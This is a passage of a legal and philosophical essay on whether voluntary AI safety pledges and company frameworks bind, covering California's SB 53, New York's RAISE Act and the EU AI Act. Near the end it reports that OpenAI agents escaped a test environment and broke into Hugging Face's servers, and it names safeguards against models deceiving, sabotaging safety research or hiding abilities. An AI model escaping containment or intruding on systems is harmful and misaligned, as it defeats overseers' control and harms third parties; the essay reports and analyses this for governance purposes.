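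Baxter also gave the example of guidelines for multinational firms that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted in 1976. The OECD described them as voluntary and "not legally enforceable". Soon afterwards the American firm Raytheon decided to close Badger, its Belgian engineering subsidiary. The workers' union invoked the guidelines, talks resumed, and the two sides reached a settlement. The guidelines evidently mattered, but that doesn't show that they were partly law, because a newspaper campaign, which nobody would call soft law, might have had the same effect.

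Separating the meanings of "soft" removes much of this disagreement. Boyle (1999), in *Some Reflections on the Relationship of Treaties and Soft Law*, distinguishes texts that are not binding, texts that state general principles instead of specific rules, and texts that no court or tribunal can readily enforce. A treaty can be hard in one sense and soft in another. Vagueness and ease of enforcement plainly come in degrees, which Weil had no reason to deny, but it's much less obvious that a text can be a treaty to some degree.

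Boyle nevertheless thinks that lawyers exaggerate how free states are to ignore non-binding texts, because states negotiate them carefully and with "at least an element of good faith commitment". He also points to the nuclear safety codes of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The codes are not binding, but customary law requires states to take due care with nuclear activities, and a state that ignores the codes has presumably failed to do so. Klabbers could accept this example, because the duty of care is fully binding and lawyers use the codes to work out what it requires.

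In *The Making of International Law*, Boyle and Chinkin (2007) set aside theories of sources and examine the processes and instruments through which people make law. A sharp line between law and non-law is awkward for that approach, because rules often cross it. The UN General Assembly declared principles on outer space in 1963, and Baxter notes that many articles of the 1967 space treaty are identical to them. A historian could reasonably treat the declaration and the treaty as stages of one development, but a judge deciding a case in 1965 would still have needed to know whether the principles were law yet.

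### Grading four instruments

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), written by political scientists and lawyers, is the most systematic attempt to replace the line between law and non-law with degrees. It grades international arrangements on three scales that can vary independently.

*Obligation* measures how far a rule legally binds those it addresses. It ranges from unconditional duties, with clear signs of an intention to be legally bound, through escape clauses and exhortations to texts that expressly deny any such intention. *Precision* is highest where only narrow questions of interpretation remain, and lowest where nobody could tell whether conduct complies. *Delegation* measures how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. It ranges from courts with binding powers to pure political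 bargaining.

Abbott and colleagues designed the scales mainly for arrangements between states, so applying them to companies takes some judgement. The table below shows grades for the Seoul pledge, Anthropic's current policy and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. It also includes the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 for comparison. Abbott and colleagues grade the treaty themselves, as binding and quite precise with almost no delegation. The other grades are this report's own, based on their criteria.

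| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | High. States ratified it, though any of them may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that its supreme interests are in danger. | High. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. | Very low. No court or inspectorate applies it. |
| EU Code of Practice | Low. Companies choose whether to sign, and the code is not itself law. | Moderate to high. Companies must report the worst incidents within a set number of days, but they decide how much risk is acceptable. | Moderate. The Commission's AI Office monitors the signatories. |
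| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Low. Anthropic calls it voluntary and can replace it. | Moderate. Risk reports are due every three to six months, but other duties depend on whether an argument is "strong". | Low. Outsiders review some of Anthropic's work and cannot overrule it. |
| Seoul pledge | Low. The text calls the commitments voluntary. | Low to moderate. Companies had a deadline for publishing a framework, but they set their own thresholds. | Very low. Nobody has authority to decide what the text means or who has broken it. |

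Surprisingly, Anthropic's policy scores higher on delegation than the 1963 Test Ban Treaty. Anthropic pays an outsider to check its compliance about once a year, whereas under the treaty each government monitored the others with its own instruments. Nobody would infer from this that Anthropic's policy is closer to being law than the treaty is. This is roughly why Abbott and colleagues give obligation the most weight, followed by delegation.

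The EU code combines weak obligation with strong delegation, a pairing that Abbott and colleagues found almost never occurs. The nearest match in their list is Agenda 21, a detailed but non-binding plan for sustainable development that UN agencies help to carry out. The code has this combination because a statute, the AI Act, backs it.

The Seoul pledge's low score on delegation makes its imprecision more serious. A vague statute can work well if courts gradually give it a definite meaning, as American courts did with the ban on conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Without a court or similar body, Abbott and colleagues point out, the actors the rule is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves. A company does this when it decides whether its own model poses an intolerable risk under the pledge.

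A precise rule can still be lenient, however. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour. A "drive slowly" sign might bring them down to 40, while a precise limit of 55 would change nothing. A company could likewise write an exact threshold that none of its models will reach for years.

None of this refutes Weil, because Abbott and colleagues offer a working definition for research and say they don't want to settle what law is. They explain in a footnote that their scale of obligation concerns whether states accept a rule "as binding or not binding" in international law, which sounds much like a yes-or-no question. A high grade is also no evidence that a commitment will last, because they deliberately left compliance out of the definition so that researchers could investigate whether more legalized rules are followed more often.

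### What judges do with soft law

Klabbers objected to the idea of degrees of law because courts can't use them. A court asked for an order or for damages has to grant the request or refuse it, so judges, he argued, end up treating a supposedly soft text either as law or as having no legal effect. The cases about press communiqués and minutes fit this description quite well. The International Court of Justice held that the minutes signed by Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, and that the Brussels communiqué did not commit Turkey to accept the court's jurisdiction in the case Greece had brought.

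Klabbers can accept that law contains nuances. In a discussion under Opinio Juris' *More soft statehood…* (2010), a blog post about whether an entity can be partly a state, the lawyer Francesco Messineo said he didn't take Klabbers to mean that law is always binary. On his reading, nuances are welcome in law if they help a judge reach an answer in reasonable time, but the judge must still decide whether somebody broke the contract.

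*Grimaldi*, which the European Court of Justice decided in 1989, is a harder case for Klabbers. Salvatore Grimaldi had worked in Belgium and wanted compensation for a hand condition that was not on the Belgian list of occupational diseases. The European Commission had recommended that member states compensate workers for diseases outside their national lists if the workers could prove the cause. The Court held that these recommendations gave Grimaldi no enforceable rights but that national judges had to take them into account, which seems to give them a third status between binding law and no legal effect.

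Klabbers could best answer that the judges' duty to consider the recommendations came from ordinary binding European law, so the recommendations did not have to be law themselves. This answer is convincing, so the sceptic's first premise probably survives. At least, nobody has shown that a rule's membership of a legal system comes in degrees. But *Grimaldi* also shows that little follows from a text not being law, since a judge may still have to consider it.

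The third premise, that only law binds, is much weaker. If "binds" means "binds legally", the premise is true by definition, and the sceptic has shown only that pledges that aren't law don't bind legally. For a more interesting conclusion, the sceptic has to mean that nothing except law can bind anyone in any way, which is very hard to believe.

### What a promise adds

If you promise to feed a neighbour's cat while she is away and then don't, you have wronged her, even though no court would enforce the promise. Philosophers disagree about why breaking such a promise wrongs the person it was made to.

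Raz's theory of law makes the company's promise plainly not law, but he accepted that promises bind morally. He thought that people have the power to take on obligations by communicating an intention to do so. If you promise to feed a friend's cat, you have a reason to feed it and also a reason not to act on certain competing reasons. These excluded reasons include good beach weather but not a broken leg. If an AI company promises to hold a model back until its safeguards are ready, a competitor's launch is presumably excluded too. Everybody knew when the company made the promise that competitors would launch models, and the promise would be pointless if that were a good enough reason to break it.

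T.M. Scanlon explained promises differently in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He thought that breaking a promise is wrong because of what you have led another person to expect. Roughly, suppose you know that someone wants assurance that you will do something, you deliberately give it, and you both know all this. Then you must do it unless they release you or you have some special justification.

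The two accounts disagree about promises that nobody believes. Suppose a man has borrowed money from his sister ten times and never repaid it. He promises to repay an eleventh loan, and she gives him the money without expecting it back. Raz can say that the man owes it, because he has communicated an intention to bind himself. Scanlon has more trouble explaining why he owes it, since the promise gave his sister no assurance. Cynicism about the AI pledges could therefore weaken them on Scanlon's view but not on Raz's. The British government seems to have taken the Seoul pledge seriously, though, judging by how Donelan described it to the public.

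It's also unclear who could release a company from such a promise. Your neighbour can tell you not to bother about the cat, but the public can't collectively release Anthropic. This doesn't make the promise void. If you promise a dying friend to look after his children, nobody can release you once he has died, and most of us would think that promise especially serious. Others may doubt that a company can have moral obligations. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can be responsible for what it does if it has procedures for forming judgements and acting on them, and a large AI company surely has those. Even someone who rejects their view could hold the executives who made the promise responsible for it.

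A promise binds people only to what they promised. The Seoul signatories said that their approaches might evolve, and Anthropic's policy provides for amendments. A company that openly changes its policy before any model crosses a threshold may therefore not have broken its word. Many of the texts also contain recommendations and aims, and a company that states an aim hasn't promised to reach it.

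Scanlon's theory still applies to aims. He thought people must take care not to create false expectations, and that anyone who carelessly creates one must take reasonable steps to prevent the resulting loss. A timely warning is often enough. So if governments plan around a company's stated aim to reach a certain level of security by the summer, and the company is going to miss it, the company ought to tell them in the spring. Anthropic's policy doesn't require such a warning before a change.

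Trump's description of the Joint Commitment as "morally binding" therefore makes sense, and it may well be correct where the text contains real promises. The sceptic could still claim that only legal duties bind *reliably*, but that is a claim about how companies and governments behave, which can't be settled by philosophy.

### Habits and social rules

A promise binds the company that made it. Could the industry also have a shared rule that applies to a company whether or not it promised anything?

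In *The Concept of Law*, Hart compared people who all go to the cinema on Saturday nights with men who all take their hats off in church. An observer would see a regular pattern in both cases, but only a man who keeps his hat on in church is thought to have done something wrong. People will criticise him, and they and most of those listening will think the criticism is justified. For Hart, this attitude distinguishes a social rule from a habit, because a rule requires at least some members of the group to treat the behaviour as a standard for everybody.

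Hart thought we speak of a social rule as imposing an obligation when the pressure to conform is serious. The rules of grammar don't impose obligations, although people often correct each other's grammar. When a rule does impose one, people usually also believe that it protects something important, and accept that following it may conflict with what a person wants to do. A rule against releasing models that help people make biological weapons would protect something important and could cost a company a great deal. It is less clear how much pressure a company would face if it broke the rule.

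Hart later accepted a criticism of this account. In a postscript published after his death, he distinguished conventions, which people follow partly because others do, from cases where everyone acts on the same independent reason. Motorists in Britain drive on the left because other motorists do, but most people refrain from murder for reasons that would hold even if murder became common. AI companies might all test for biological risks simply because each fears a disaster and the lawsuits that would follow, in which case their shared practice would not be a convention.

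Pasqua writes in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* that compliance with voluntary AI standards depends on reputational incentives, public scrutiny and companies' internal governance, and may give way under strong commercial or political pressure. Breaking a standard can damage a company's reputation only if somebody thinks that breaking it is wrong. Journalists, customers and the company's own engineers might accept the standard while its managers consider only the damage a scandal would do. Hart allowed for people like these managers, who follow a rule to avoid trouble, but he thought that a rule could not exist if everyone were like them.

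Baxter noticed that civil servants who keep informal undertakings to other governments have more ordinary motives, namely bureaucratic habit and a wish to protect their ministry's "credit-rating". Safety staff at AI companies may be similar. A team that has run the same tests before every release for three years will probably run them again unless someone tells it to stop.

### Brunnée and Toope: obligation from practice

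Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope make the bolder claim in *Legitimacy and Legality in International Law* (2010) that shared practice can create *legal* obligation even without a recognised source. Toope was already moving in this direction in 2001, when he and Finnemore objected in *Alternatives to “Legalization”* that the three scales of obligation, precision and delegation were "unnecessarily narrow", because law is embedded in a society's practices, beliefs and traditions.

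Brunnée and Toope's theory has three requirements. First, a group has to develop shared understandings about what it is doing and why. Second, its rules must meet the eight criteria of legality that the American philosopher Lon Fuller set out in *The Morality of Law* (1964). Rules should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to follow and reasonably stable, and officials should abide by them. Third, people have to keep applying the rules in a way that respects those criteria. If they stop, the obligation fades, even if the rule is still in a treaty.

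The AI commitments meet some of Fuller's criteria. The Seoul pledge and the company frameworks are public, unlike the American government's framework of August 2026. The commitments apply to future conduct, and companies can generally comply with them. But they are unclear, since the frameworks rarely define how much risk is tolerable, and unstable, at least at Anthropic, which often revises its policy. They are also hardly general, because each company sets its own thresholds. On Brunnée and Toope's theory, the commitments probably don't create legal obligations yet, but they could if companies agreed on common thresholds and followed them consistently.

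Positivists object that Fuller's criteria measure how well a rule guides people, and that a rule can do this well without being law. The rules of a golf club, for example, can be general, public, clear, stable and faithfully applied. Conversely, much tax legislation is barely comprehensible but is still law. Raz compared these virtues to the sharpness of a knife, which makes the knife better, though a blunt knife is still a knife. D'Aspremont adds the practical worry that international lawyers would stop understanding one another without a common idea of what counts as a legal act.

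The objection seems right about the word "legal". A judge can't decide whether a company has broken the law just by finding that the industry's practice is clear and stable. But the positivist can use nearly everything else in Brunnée and Toope's theory to explain why people are loyal to some rules and not others. For example, companies will quite plausibly feel less bound by a policy that its author rewrites every few weeks.

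### Do AI developers accept a common rule?

At least a dozen companies have published safety frameworks, and the frameworks have much in common. By Hart's test, this shows only that the companies behave alike, which has explanations other than a shared rule. The companies hire from the same small group of researchers, fear the same disasters and lawsuits, and face pressure from governments. Evidence from before 2026 is more informative, because a framework published now may show only that a company is obeying the California statute.

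How companies react when one of them departs from the standard would be more telling evidence. If they accept a common rule, one would expect them to criticise a rival that skips its safety tests, citing the standard as well as the danger, and the rival to deny the breach or offer an excuse. A company that replied "we never had to do that" would be treating the standard as a habit, like going to the cinema on Saturdays. Companies admitting their own breaches, or keeping to the standard after a competitor had dropped it, would be even stronger evidence that they accept a rule.

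The response to xAI's Grok 4 model provides some evidence of this kind. xAI released the model in July 2025 without publishing a report on its safety testing. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called the company's approach to safety irresponsible. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless and complained that it departed from other major developers' practices. Marks's complaint almost exactly matches Hart's description of a group member treating deviation from a shared standard as a ground for criticism. xAI published a safety document for the model the following month. However, Barak and Marks were speaking for themselves, and both worked for competitors of xAI.

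The next month, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, including those made at Seoul. It did not point out that they were voluntary, which suggests that it expected people to regard a breach as a fault. Google's motive may have been public relations, but its reply makes sense only if the audience accepts the standard.

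In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed breaches of its own policy, including finishing one set of tests three days late. This is good evidence that people at Anthropic treat the policy as a rule, though the admission did the company little harm and only Anthropic had adopted that rule. When Anthropic weakened its promises in 2026, critics treated the change as a wrong, not just a change of plan. Their reaction is better evidence of how critics regard such promises than of how other developers do.

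All of this evidence concerns testing and publishing. It suggests that by 2025 developers had accepted, to some extent, a rule roughly like "test your model before release and tell people what you found." There is much less evidence of a shared rule against releasing a model whose risks are too high, partly because the companies have never agreed on what level of risk is too high.

The competitor clauses in the companies' frameworks only partly fit Hart's idea of a convention, in which each member's reasons for conforming include the conformity of the rest. OpenAI's 2025 clause fits in that it made the company's safeguards depend on a rival's. But where everyone drives on the left, motorists who see one person driving on the right don't take it as permission to do the same, and OpenAI had reserved something close to that permission.

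Legally binding rules can have the same weakness. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of poison gas in war, and several major military powers joined it on the condition that they could use gas against any state that used it first, or against that state's allies. Baxter worried that a single "whiff" of gas, perhaps from a state that thought it was acting lawfully, could end the whole ban.

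## Statutes that require companies to follow their own frameworks

In the findings of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), California's legislature observed that the major AI developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. It therefore made such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers, whether or not they accept a common rule. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The statute requires each of these developers to write its own rules and follow them, but does not specify how safe its models must be.

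### How SB 53 works

The main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A company that built an equally capable model with less computing power would fall outside the definition, however dangerous the model was. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change these definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

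Section 22757.12, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains the central duty. A large developer "shall write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, the protections based on those thresholds, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company.

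The framework must address catastrophic risks, which the statute defines as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the statute lists, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, conducting a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

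A company could satisfy the duty to describe its approach even if that approach is fairly weak. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators, states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks.

Other duties make it easier to check what a company does. By the time it releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments, outsiders' role in them and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular, confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of its models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk or whether it is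 complying with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity. A suit for the penalty may be "brought only by the Attorney General", so customers and competitors cannot bring one. The statute does not specify how to count violations, so a company that skips a required test on three models may have committed one violation or three.

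The Attorney General also has to find out about a breach. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030 and set the maximum penalty at $10 million, but legislators dropped the audits and cut the penalty to answer opponents' concerns. Detecting a breach now depends heavily on the company's own safety staff. If employees who work on critical safety risks report a suspected breach to the Attorney General, the statute forbids the company to punish them for it.

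### What a company may still change

Suppose a company's framework bars it from releasing any model that scores above 60 on a test of weapons knowledge until an outside laboratory has tried to defeat the safeguards. A new model scores 65, and the laboratory needs another six weeks. If the company releases the model before then, it has broken its framework and the Attorney General can sue.

But SB 53 allows the company to instead raise the threshold to 70, publish the new text with an explanation that the old test overstated the danger, and release the model the same afternoon. A company that makes a material change must publish "the modified frontier AI framework and a justification for that modification within 30 days", but the statute sets no standard for the justification. A weak explanation would not breach the ban on misleading statements if it were sincere, though one the company knew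 to be false probably would.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its current framework but lets the developer weaken it. The law therefore helps with two of the three parts of durability. A large developer must now have a framework, and it has a legal reason to follow that framework even when doing so is expensive. The law does much less to protect the framework's content. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that it ensures developers' commitments can't be "abandoned quietly". That is accurate, though developers can still abandon them publicly.

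Even the publicity could come late, because the 30 days seem to start when the company makes the change. Halliburton had to give its employees notice of changes to its arbitration scheme *before* they took effect. Under SB 53 a company could arguably change its framework on 1 March, release a model under the new rules on 2 March and publish those rules on 31 March. The Attorney General could reasonably reply that the statute requires a company to publish and comply with the same framework, so the published text governs until another replaces it. The report that accompanies each new model should also expose a secret change. Still, no provision requires a company to wait between changing a rule and relying on the change.

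SB 53 does not directly enforce the Seoul pledge either. The promise not to deploy a model that is too risky has legal effect under the statute only if a company copies it into its framework, and only until the company removes it.

### Whether the framework is now law

Hart's way of tracing a rule's validity shows that OpenAI has a legal duty to follow its framework. SB 53 imposes that duty, and SB 53 is valid because California's constitution gives the legislature and the governor the power to make statutes. This doesn't settle whether the framework is itself part of California's law, as a county by-law is part of English law, or is something outside the law to which the law refers.

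Raz gave the best-known argument for the second possibility. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) he described legal systems as open, meaning that they give binding force to norms that do not belong to them. If a golf club expels a member without the hearing its rules promise, a court may order the club to take her back, but the rule it enforces is still the club's. Similarly, a Californian judge applies the French Civil Code to a contract governed by French law without making the code part of Californian law.

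SB 53 contains another example. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or "guidance document" on incident reporting, which a developer may then choose to follow instead of the state's reporting rules. A developer that does so and fails to meet the federal standard violates SB 53. Guidance that may not be binding under federal law would therefore have legal effect in California, though it would be odd to say that it had become Californian legislation. The legislature required the federal standard to be at least substantially equivalent to California's own, but it set no such minimum for the companies' frameworks.

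Kelsen would have disagreed with Raz about the Civil Code as well as the framework. In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), he argued that when a state tells its courts to apply foreign law, it incorporates the foreign rules into its own law. On his theory, the California legislature has authorised each large developer to create norms by publishing a framework, much as it authorises a corporation to make by-laws. SB 53 also instructs officials to impose a sanction, which is what a voluntary promise lacked for Kelsen. The complete legal norm is roughly that a court ought to penalise a developer that does not do what its framework requires, and the framework fills in the details.

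Raz's position fits these statutes somewhat less easily than the golf club example suggests. He thought that a legal system supports outside norms without adopting them when it does so to respect how other groups govern themselves or to let people arrange their own affairs. California's legislature required frameworks to protect the public and to "leverage industry expertise", not to let OpenAI arrange its affairs as it liked. That is closer to the usual reason for letting a government agency write regulations.

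Even so, Raz's description seems to fit better. An agency's regulations apply to other people, but each framework binds only the company that wrote it, so two competitors can follow opposite rules without either breaking the law. The statute also refers to the developer's "own" framework and never describes writing one as making law.

An engineer at OpenAI doesn't need to know whether Kelsen or Raz is right, because the company has a legal duty on both accounts. The answer matters more to anyone comparing how long laws and promises last. When a company relaxes a threshold, on Kelsen's account it has weakened a legal norm that bound it. On Raz's account, the law is as strict as before and only the company's policy has changed. So two researchers could agree about every event and still disagree about how often law gets weaker.

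### Anthropic's two documents

A company that must by law follow its own rules has a reason to be careful about which rules the requirement covers. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to serve as its framework under the statute. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the risks of sabotage by AI and loss of control over it. Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy", describing what the company thinks best practice should be even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

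If this separation works, Anthropic can face a penalty for breaking the compliance document but not for breaking the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. It also did not have to justify its frequent revisions of that policy in 2026 to California. SB 53 probably does not enforce even the firm promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

The separation may not hold. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy fits that description fairly well. The Attorney General could argue that a company can't escape the statute by giving a document a different title. Anthropic could reply that the law requires only one framework, which it has designated. No court appears to have decided the question.

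The voluntary policy isn't wholly outside the statute, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer asserts about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic falsely reported that a safeguard promised only in its Responsible Scaling Policy was in place, the false report could violate the statute even if failing to implement the safeguard did not.

There is a reasonable case for keeping two documents, one enforceable and one not. If every ambitious sentence carried a possible penalty, lawyers would remove those sentences, and the public would lose a statement of what the company thinks safety requires. But the enforceable document may then be the less demanding one.

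### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The statute had been in force for about five weeks when someone accused OpenAI of breaking it. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes it as the first model the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

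The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, argued that this classification triggered a further requirement. The framework called for special safeguards against a high-risk model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

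OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the extra safeguards to apply only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work, and that a company should clarify an unclear rule before a release.

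Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. He complained that OpenAI had neither admitted a breach nor updated its plan before the release. Under the statute, OpenAI could have added the words "in conjunction with long-range autonomy" to its framework a day before the release and published a reason, which would have left very little to argue about. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law demands so little.

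Without the statute, OpenAI's reading of its own policy would have been final in practice. Under SB 53, a court could decide what the framework meant when OpenAI released the model, but only if the Attorney General brings a case. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The same month, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta said that he was building an AI accountability programme. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have followed.

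The Midas Project made a second accusation in September. By then OpenAI had two documents, as Anthropic did. It had published a Frontier Governance Framework for regulators in May and kept the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of its approach. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the new document commits OpenAI to assigning each model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It did assess the models under the Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied.

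This looks like a stronger case than the first, because it is much easier to tell whether a tier is missing than whether a model has long-range autonomy. One of the four gaps, harmful manipulation, may not matter in California because it is not among the catastrophic risks in SB 53. OpenAI could argue that this part of its document falls outside the statute, but it could hardly argue the same about loss of control.

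Bonta eventually sued OpenAI over a different matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the incident fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. SB 53's reporting duty mostly covers incidents that injure someone or cause a catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In August, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to extend it to models still in training or evaluation.

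The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September, and the state sued on 16 November. The title page of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, although the allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" resembles a claim under SB 53. Besides seeking penalties, Bonta is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory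 has identified.

### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and companies could not have avoided the ban by changing their own policies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53, and the amendments removed the ban. The amended act still goes further than SB 53 in some respects. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and sets higher penalties for repeated violations.

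The European Union's AI Act directly requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

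The act's duties apply whether or not a company signs the code. A signatory can rely on the code to demonstrate that it complies with the act, while a company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, has to show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The code's safety chapter requires a signatory to write a framework, follow it and give the Commission's AI Office any update within five business days. It also names four risks that every such framework must cover. The same four appear in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which suggests that OpenAI wrote the document with EU rules in mind as well as California's.

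Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, require a company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also impose fines, and must take commitments made under the code into account when it sets the amount.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
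|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who writes the framework | The company | The company | The company, following the code's outline if it has signed |
| Safety duty that doesn't depend on the framework | No | No, after the amendments | Yes, to assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Who enforces it | The Attorney General | The state's attorney general, with a new oversight office | The European Commission |
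| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The third row matters most to whether a company can weaken its commitments. If the company in the earlier example raised its threshold from 60 to 70 and published a sincere explanation, California would have no grounds to object, but the Commission could still find that the new threshold left a systemic risk inadequately controlled. Companies have plenty of room to argue about what counts as adequate, and the Commission has had its powers for only four months, so this protection is largely untested. On Raz's account, the code, like a Californian framework, is a standard outside the law to which the law gives some effect. The AI Act gives the code less effect than SB 53 gives a framework, since breaching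 the code is not automatically a breach of the act. But the act still imposes a legal duty if the code or the framework turns out to be too lenient.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, describes three proposals as they stood on 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and allow the government to block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, no matter how often they rewrote their own frameworks. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies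 and make developers liable for unintentional harm their models cause to others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

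## Legal liability for breaking a public promise

Congress has passed none of those bills, but a company that breaks a safety promise could still face a claim under consumer protection, contract or securities law. These much older laws cover statements about AI safety just as they cover statements about other products and businesses. The table lists the main types of claim under American law.

| Route | What the claimant must show | Who can sue | Usual remedy | Main obstacle |
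|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | An order to stop, with penalties if the company breaks the order | Vague claims don't count |
| California's unfair competition law | An unlawful or unfair practice, or one likely to deceive the public | Public prosecutors, and private parties who lost money or property | Injunctions and restitution, plus penalties in public suits | Private claimants need a loss of their own |
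| Contract | An offer, acceptance, something given in return, and a breach | The other party | Damages | The public gave nothing in return |
| Promissory estoppel | A clear promise, reasonable reliance on it, and injustice unless a court enforces it | Whoever relied on the promise | Often only the losses from relying on it | Few people change their plans because of a safety pledge |
| Securities fraud | A material false statement, made knowingly or recklessly, that caused investors a loss | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Damages, or penalties in the Commission's suits | Courts treat many statements of principle as immaterial |
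| False statements in a share registration | A material false statement or omission when the registration took effect | Buyers of the registered shares | Damages | The same, though buyers need not prove intent |

### The privacy-policy precedent

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Since the late 1990s, the FTC has treated a company that publishes a privacy policy and ignores it as deceiving its customers, even though Section 5 doesn't require companies to have one.

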